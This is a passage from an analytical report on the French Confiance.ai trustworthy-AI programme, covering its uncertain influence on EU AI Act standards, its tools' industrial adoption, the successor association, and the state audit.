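It is much harder to show that ideas from the programme ended up in a standard. IRT SystemX called Confiance.ai an active participant in recommending norms related to the AI Act's risks. The summary of the closing white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, calls the programme a "bidirectional partaker" in regulation, one that both followed the expected European constraints and contributed to them. Neither text names a definition, test or clause that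 came from the programme.

Confiance.ai may still have contributed to the standards. JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential while it works on them, and published standards do not credit individual passages to the experts who proposed them. An engineer from Thales or the CEA could have rewritten half a page of a draft without outsiders knowing. The claim of influence therefore cannot be checked publicly, which is a reason to treat it as unproven.

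The draft on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These are close to the four data requirements that Cappi and colleagues apply to landing systems, and to the scores that the programme's DQM library computes. The similarity is weak evidence that French research shaped the draft, because Article 10 of the Act already requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, complete, and as free of errors as possible. The committee had to cover those requirements whoever its members were.

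The same caution applies to the three subjects where one would most expect the programme to appear.

In February 2026, JTC 21's trustworthiness framework had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The first had gone to the Commission for checking before its enquiry, and the second was due to follow. By August the committee had split the framework into five parts. The programme's list of trust attributes covers many of the same topics, but so do the chapters of the Act, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the programme influenced the framework.

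The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, went to the Commission in December 2025 for checking before its enquiry. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. Confiance.ai concentrated on safety and engineering and had dropped fairness and privacy from the main headings of its attributes, so it could have helped at most with the health and safety part of the standard.

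JTC 21 began a separate project on robustness on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The first rules for high-risk systems apply less than sixteen months later. The committee can build on its earlier text, which covers accuracy and robustness together. But European standards take about six years on average, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026).

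The international series ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, also comes closest to the programme's own techniques. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes it as helping users select, apply and manage such methods to prove robustness. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which according to the ISO/IEC draft allow a wide exploration of the input space and can reinforce any other way of assessing robustness. An engineer who follows the programme's sequence of perturbation tests and then proofs could cite both parts.

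The votes on Part 3 were due by 27 April 2026. Luxembourg's data sheet listed the series as published in July, without separating the parts. JTC 21 opened a project to adopt Part 2 unchanged as a European standard, but the last step on Genorma's record is the close of a review in January 2023, and the project is not among the committee's main drafts. So Part 2 is available to any company but gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. The CEA works on formal methods and sits on ISO committees, so a contribution to Part 2 is plausible but unconfirmed.

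In aviation, the programme and the AS6983 standard may have influenced each other. Airbus and Thales, both founding members of the programme, co-chair the group that writes the European version of the standard, and the programme took the structure of its method from the standard's draft. The W-shaped cycle, which looks like the programme's own idea, came from EASA's guidance. Even if the final AS6983 closely matches the programme's method, it will be impossible to tell from the two texts which one followed the other.

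### The label with VDE

In 2022 the programme signed a memorandum of understanding with VDE, a large German technology association, to create a French-German certification label for responsible AI. The label would have shown buyers that an outside body had checked a product.

In March 2024, two years later, IRT SystemX still described the label as a future one and gave no criteria, testing body or date. The European Trustworthy AI Association's November 2025 account of its aims invites certification bodies to run pilots with industrial partners ahead of the standards, but does not mention the label. The agreement seems to have ended without a certificate that a company could apply for.

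A label needs agreed criteria, which JTC 21 has been working on since 2023. The AI Act also weakened the commercial case for a label. A voluntary label gives no presumption of conformity, so a company with a high-risk system would have had to pay for the label and still prove compliance. The best market was probably products like Renault's weld-inspection system, where the law may impose few requirements but the buyer's quality managers want an independent opinion.

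### Article 15, worked through

Article 15 is the part of the Act closest to the programme's engineering. It has four main requirements, and the weld inspector is a good example to test against them because so much about it is public. The Act probably does not class the inspector as high-risk, since it is used in the factory and is not part of the car, so the example only shows what a company under the Act would face.

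| What Article 15 asks for | Evidence from the programme's methods | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate level of accuracy, declared to the user | Missed defects and false alarms on photographs kept out of training, for each seam | Very low miss rates: catching all of 320 defects is compatible with a true miss rate of 0.9% |
| Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Blur and lighting tests with AIMOS, alarms from the input monitor, and UNKNOWN as a fallback | Behaviour under conditions that nobody listed, such as oil on the metal |
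| Resilience to attack, including manipulated inputs | Adversarial attacks, followed by proofs with PyRAT | Larger manipulations than the proof covers, and tampering with the training data |
| Consistent performance throughout the system's life | A second evaluation on the factory's processor, and monitoring in service | Detection of slow drift, since the published trial of the monitor judged each image separately |

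The legal and technical vocabularies differ, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to bring them closer together in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. In machine-learning research, "robustness" often means resistance to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in the input. The Act treats deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for errors and faults that arise in normal use. The programme's mathematical proofs of local robustness therefore fit best under cybersecurity, while the simpler tests of blur and darkness are more relevant to the Act's paragraph on robustness.

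A company might want to show that its inspection system still works when a lamp is failing, and require that accuracy fall by at most two points when photographs are 20% darker. Its engineers can run the programme's perturbation tests, prove where possible that the limit holds over the whole range of darkening, repeat the tests on the factory's processor, and put the results into an assurance case.

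This is good evidence because an assessor could repeat each step. But it doesn't show that two points and 20% were the right limits, and the Act requires only that robustness be appropriate.

The harmonised standard might settle that, but there are reasons to doubt it. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance must remain stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. The paper finds that the standards planned for the Act aim to cover every sector at once and do not yet offer that level of detail, although the Commission recognised in its request that a range of technical options is needed.

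For example, one company might allow a loss of at most two points at 20% darkening, while another accepts a loss of ten points at 5%. If the standard only requires companies to choose limits, test against them and keep a record, both comply and get the presumption of conformity, although the second company's inspector is much more fragile.

*Lost in Vagueness* proposes a layered standard that adds specific rules for particular contexts to the general ones. The programme would have most to offer on the specific rules, because its robustness process already matches the tools to the problem, the data and the perturbation, a level of detail the general standards lack. The companies' own cases could also supply realistic limits, but the partners kept most of the detailed results confidential, so a standards committee cannot use them to set those limits.

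AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency, has published a non-binding guide to robustness for companies to use until the harmonised standard exists. The guide identifies prEN 18229-2 as the key text to follow, but since the committee split its framework, that number has belonged to the draft on transparency.

### Who gains from standards that industry writes

Confiance.ai was a consortium of large companies, and its members lead the European group on aviation. IRT SystemX announced in 2024 that the partners planned to make their methods "a global de facto standard". Such companies may write rules that suit themselves.

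These companies could gain without acting in bad faith. If a standard required a W-shaped process with two evaluations, Thales would have little to change, because it already works that way, while a start-up would have to build the process before selling anything. Large firms can also afford to send people to committee meetings. In a presentation to officers of the standards committees, ETUC (2026) said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Trade unions have a right to give an opinion, which ETUC described as having limited force. The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC hold the votes, and ETUC does not have an expert in each.

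The emergency measures of October 2025 made the problem worse by giving the most delayed drafts to a small group of people who were already active. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that the people who know how a network fails on a production line mostly work for companies, and that a standard written without them might demand tests nobody can carry out. Bezombes insisted that start-ups and small firms can contribute, and should, because the rules will affect them directly. Small firms also lose when there is no standard, since they are the least able to devise their own proof of compliance. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. Confiance.ai also addressed the cost by releasing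 its method and many of its tools for anyone to use.

Even ETUC (2025) accepts that technical standards are set mainly by and for business, but it objects that others need to be able to take part when the subject calls for it.

That seems the right place to draw the line. Company engineers are the natural people to write rules on how long a processor may take to respond or how to test a network against blur, and in aviation a public regulator oversees them on passengers' behalf. The objection is much stronger for rules on acceptable risk or fundamental rights, because the people who bear the harm do not help write them. The AI Act sends both kinds of question to the same committee. Opening participation to all does not answer the objection, because a small charity that cannot pay someone to attend dozens of meetings is in practice absent.

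The national bodies' votes offer some protection, as the failure of EN 18286's enquiry shows, but these bodies draw on much the same pool of experts. The Commission's check before it cites a standard is a second protection, but the Commission is under pressure to deliver standards quickly.

Outsiders also find it hard to learn who the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, questioned the Commission about transparency in JTC 21 and the range of its experts, then took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In a 2026 letter to the Commission's president, the Ombudsman credited the Commission with efforts to make the process inclusive but found that important issues remained. On 27 November 2026 she asked it to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked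 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission had already proposed a wider reform in October. It would cut the average time to develop a European standard from about six years to four, and strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Companies could also use some intermediate results to show compliance before a standard is finished. The goals of speed and inclusion conflict, as they did in JTC 21. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

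## What industry adopted and who maintains the results

Companies can use an engineering tool without waiting for a harmonised standard, so members' continued use of Confiance.ai's tools after the funding ended in September 2024 is a more direct test of the programme than its influence on committees. The published accounts use "tested", "integrated" and "deployed" loosely. Engineers can test a tool once on a sample case and never use it again, and a company can write a tool into its procedures before any product has gone through them. In the accounts that name companies, only NeuralDE, the library that cleans Air Liquide's camera images, clearly runs in a member's daily operations.

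### What the members use

The table gives the furthest use on record for six of the founding companies, and who reported it.

| Company | Furthest use on record | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Air Liquide | NeuralDE cleans images in the production system that counts gas bottles | IRT SystemX |
| Valeo | The data-quality library DQM forms part of its engineering method | IRT SystemX |
| Thales | Its own engineering process for AI keeps the programme's W cycle and trust attributes | Thales |
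| Renault | Trials on weld inspection, and a plan to add the testing tool AIMOS to quality control | IRT SystemX, CEA-List |
| Airbus | Trials on collision-avoidance networks, and compliance tools from its subsidiary Airbus Protect | CEA-List, ActuIA |
| Safran | A trial of the dataset tool DebiAI | IRT SystemX |

The claim about Air Liquide comes from the library's developers. Martin Gonzalez, a project lead at IRT SystemX, announced "the deployment of NeuralDE in Air Liquide's production pipeline" in the institute's 2025 brochure, but gave no date or number of sites. The deployment is credible, because Air Liquide was a close partner and would probably have objected to a false statement. It matters less for critical systems, because a wrong bottle count costs money and perhaps delays a delivery. Mangeant, who now heads data and AI at Air Liquide, separates safety-critical from business-critical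 applications in his November 2025 slides. Stock counting is at most business-critical.

The Valeo entry is also a claim by IRT SystemX, which developed DQM with Atos and the CEA. The institute does not report how many Valeo projects have used DQM to score a dataset, or whether a poor score ever stopped a project.

Renault's welding case is the best known, but its outcome is unclear. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation describes the AI component as not yet developed. That description probably dates from the time of the 2025 competition, so it does not rule out a later deployment. The association was still using welding as an example in July 2026, when Mines Saint-Étienne listed a talk on welding and anomaly detection by the association's secretary-general, Yann Gasté.

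Airbus Protect's tools help customers comply with regulation, so they are not evidence that Airbus uses the programme's methods on an aircraft. Thales has gone furthest in adopting the method as a whole, but the evidence for this is its white paper, which describes how engineers should work, not how many products have gone through the process.

Some of the tools were not ready for production. TADkit combines more than ten methods for finding anomalies in time series, such as machine sensor readings, and the partners applied it to cases from Air Liquide and Naval Group. IRT SystemX rates it at technology readiness level 3, an experimental proof of concept, on a scale that ends at 9, a system proven in operation. The institute also calls TADkit's components "operational", but at level 3 that can only mean that the software runs.

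LeMagIT's *Trustworthy AI Association*, a press report from the association's launch in September 2025, describes trustworthy AI as already in production at several large groups, but the examples from the launch conference fall short of that. Siemens Mobility had put AI on an automated train that was still running at a test centre. The sports retailer Decathlon had paused an AI pricing project because the national branches meant to use it did not understand the results. Neither company was a founding member of Confiance.ai, but Decathlon's experience resembles Renault's, where the algorithm also worked well and the people who had to rely on it hesitated.

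Three of the association's promoters, from Thales, Sopra Steria and IRT SystemX, insisted to LeMagIT that its work would become an asset for European industry only if companies put the tools into production. A year after the programme ended, its leaders still spoke of this as a condition to be met.

### From the programme to the association

In March 2024, the Confiance.ai partners announced that they would create a foundation to keep the results usable. Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and IRT SystemX then led a one-year incubation, with support from the state investment plan France 2030. They designed a membership model and delivered about 30 open-source releases in four quarterly batches, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association. They created the association in Brussels in September 2025 as an international non-profit organisation.

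Airbus, Atos, Renault and Valeo, the other four founding companies of Confiance.ai, did not lead the incubation. They did not necessarily withdraw, since LeMagIT counts Airbus among the association's members at the launch and Renault supports the weld case. However, neither account names Renault or Valeo as members of the association, although the two companies supplied some of the best public cases.

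More than 30 organisations had joined by November 2025. They include companies in defence, services, education and certification, and AI laboratories in eight countries, including Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada. The membership is smaller than the programme's, and a much smaller share of it is French.

Members pool the costs of maintaining the tools, and the association offers their engineers expert support and training. Its November 2025 summary does not include a budget or staff count, so outsiders cannot judge how much maintenance the pool can pay for. Working groups cover communication, training, standards, science and industrial use, and the founders planned another for defence companies, whose problems with AI are unusual. The scientific group writes the research roadmap with the laboratories, while the industrial group helps companies deploy the tools and collects their complaints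 and requests.

The association depends heavily on IRT SystemX. The association's president, Nicolas Rebierre, manages research and development at the institute, and its secretary-general, Gasté, is a product owner there. This gives the association people who know the tools, but it also repeats a weakness of the Grand Challenge, which lost momentum when its coordinators left.

The European Commission has offered help that would make the programme's software easier to distribute but would not pay for bug fixes. Some of the software is to appear on AI-on-Demand, an EU platform for sharing AI resources. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *AIoD Positioned as a Key Pillar at the Trustworthy AI Summit* (2025) presents the platform's services as ready to support the association's expansion.

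### How much of the output has a maintainer

The programme produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools. At the launch, Rebierre announced about 100 assets, including 25 open-source tools and seven tools that the association would support in production.

The other tools have not necessarily disappeared. The CEA, for instance, licenses its closed-source verifier PyRAT itself. The totals are rough because people count different things. The Cour des comptes counts more than a hundred software components, about twice Mangeant's figure. The numbers for the nine functional sets on his slide of the catalogue add up to 266, probably because many items belong to more than one set.

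Support matters more for critical systems than for most software. If a manufacturer bases part of an assurance case on a robustness test and retrains its model every year for fifteen years, its engineers must rerun the test each time with a tool that still works on current computers and gives results comparable to the earlier ones. An open licence allows them to repair the tool themselves, but their company then bears the whole cost, which the association was meant to spread.

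There were about 30 releases during the incubation, little more than one for each open-source tool. For 2026, the association planned to recruit members across Europe, add tools that members contribute, and support users. *European Trustworthy AI Association*, a profile on the partner-finding site b2match, describes continuous updates with research partners but names no new tool. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper on putting trustworthy AI into practice, presents the association alongside Responsible Ai UK, the British programme that published it.

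### Quebec, the master's degree and a start-up

Confiance IA, a programme in Quebec, works on the same problem. Companies from different sectors study generic use cases and jointly develop methods and tools for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is, before they reach the stage of competing. The Computer Research Institute of Montreal (CRIM) is its trustee. Confiance.ai and Confiance IA signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024, after working together for more than a year, and planned to share use cases, methods and tools. IRT SystemX's announcement lists no joint result.

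The master's degree in trustworthy AI was still a plan in March 2024 and started that September. IRT SystemX runs it with CentraleSupélec Exed, the continuing-education arm of an engineering school near Paris. The first cohort had twelve students, a mix of recent graduates and working engineers, which is very few for the French aircraft, car and defence industries together. But the degree may outlast some of the tools, because a graduate who can write a testable ODD takes that skill to an employer whether or not anyone maintains the software.

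The partners also planned a start-up that would sell online software for governing AI components within a company's engineering process, according to ActuIA. Sopra Steria already offered services for putting trustworthy AI into industrial use.

### What the state's auditors found

The Cour des comptes covered the programme briefly in its November 2025 report on the national AI strategy. It criticised how the state tracked the Grand Challenge's money and results, and noted that Confiance.ai had put its components online "à divers niveaux de maturité" (at various levels of maturity) and had published a white paper in October 2022. It did not assess whether companies use the components. It was more direct about the other AI challenge, on medical diagnosis, and called its record mixed.

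The report has a separate passage on trustworthy AI, which does not mention Confiance.ai. In that passage, the auditors credit France with winning a part in all five EU calls for AI testing facilities, setting up a national institute for AI evaluation and security, and building a leaderboard for language models in French. Confiance.ai may be missing because the passage covers the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, and the Grand Challenge belonged to the first. But the programme ran until September 2024 and released its method during the second phase, so the omission suggests that it had little importance in the strategy by then.

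The state began the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first. In 2025, the auditors still considered it essential to evaluate thoroughly the main schemes since 2018. France therefore spent up to €30 million on Confiance.ai without publicly establishing what industry gained from it. The auditors could not judge the association's work because they gathered their evidence between March and May 2025, before it existed.

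The auditors' findings on another state-funded scheme support Confiance.ai's purpose. In about a dozen "AI Challenges", companies and public bodies sponsored AI solutions to their own problems. The sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, which the auditors link to the lack of any rigorous evaluation of how robust the solutions were. Confiance.ai was building methods for that kind of evaluation. Only one of its own thirteen industrial cases clearly reached production use, a similar rate, but the comparison is rough because the partners chose their cases to try out methods and did not set out to deploy every one.

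The government judged the results more favourably. Bruno Bonnell, who was responsible for France 2030, called them "significant" in March 2024, six months before the work ended. He was speaking for the programme's funder.

### The generative AI gap

Confiance.ai started almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and its partners left most work on text for later. The association lists sentiment analysis of social media among the cases, and Air Liquide used generative AI to clean its images, but the published methods deal mainly with components that classify, detect or forecast. In March 2024 the partners named generative AI, hybrid AI and cybersecurity as subjects for new projects.

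The Cour des comptes found that the national strategy had also failed to anticipate generative AI, and that the state had to move money to it afterwards. A better defence of the programme is that a weld-inspection or collision-avoidance system does not need a language model. For functions like these, a small network with a fixed set of answers is easier to test and certify, so the programme's choice still looks right.

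That defence does not cover what the same companies now want to do. ActuIA reports that the partners' new research includes generative AI for managing technical knowledge. Suppose an aircraft maker wants an assistant that answers mechanics' questions from its maintenance manuals. The programme's methods would help unevenly:

- Engineers can list the aircraft and manuals that the ODD covers, but they cannot set limits on how a mechanic phrases a question, as they can for the angle of a weld.
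- DQM and DebiAI need a dataset to examine. A company that buys a language model usually has no access to the training data.
- A proof of local robustness shows that one of a few fixed answers stays the same. An assistant can phrase a correct answer in countless ways, so there is no single output to hold constant.
- Metamorphic testing carries over well. Engineers can ask for the same bolt's tightening torque in two different wordings and check that both answers give the same number.
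- An assurance case can still organise the argument, but engineers would have less evidence to put into it.

At the launch conference, Shalina Misra of Sopra Steria listed further unsolved problems, including AI agents, the security of the models themselves, and errors that spread when a system combines several kinds of data. In November 2025 the association compared its task to that of Sisyphus, because each new technique creates demand for new uses, with trust problems that need more research. The comparison is fair, and it makes the association's unknown budget more worrying.

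### Evidence from participants, and no certified product

Most of the evidence for the programme's success comes from its participants. IRT SystemX reports the deployments of libraries it helped to write, CEA-List reports the trials of its own testing tool, and the association describes the whole collection as "applied and validated". Open licences let outsiders download and check software such as NeuralDE or DebiAI, but running the software cannot confirm claims about its use inside a factory, and companies have good reasons to keep details of their production lines secret.

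Outsiders have checked some of the work. Mangeant counts 85 scientific publications, including a paper on TADkit accepted by a leading machine-learning journal. Journal reviewers can judge whether a technique is sound, but not whether a company uses it. LNE also tested the weld monitor independently. The false-alarm figures from that test are among the less flattering results the partners have published, which is a good reason to want more independent tests.

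The most serious criticism is that no product is publicly known to owe its certification to the method. IRT SystemX's 2025 brochure, Mangeant's slides and the association's summary all promote the programme's results, but none names such a product. The programme's supporters can point out that the relevant aviation and European standards were unfinished throughout the programme, which left little to certify against, and that many of the industrial cases were prototypes.

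These are good explanations for the absence, but the programme's main promise, that evidence assembled in this way will persuade an authority, is still untested. Renault's quality managers could have provided a smaller test without waiting for any standard, but the partners have not reported what the managers decided. A published pilot with a certification body, including the assessors' objections, would be much stronger evidence than another trial of a single tool.
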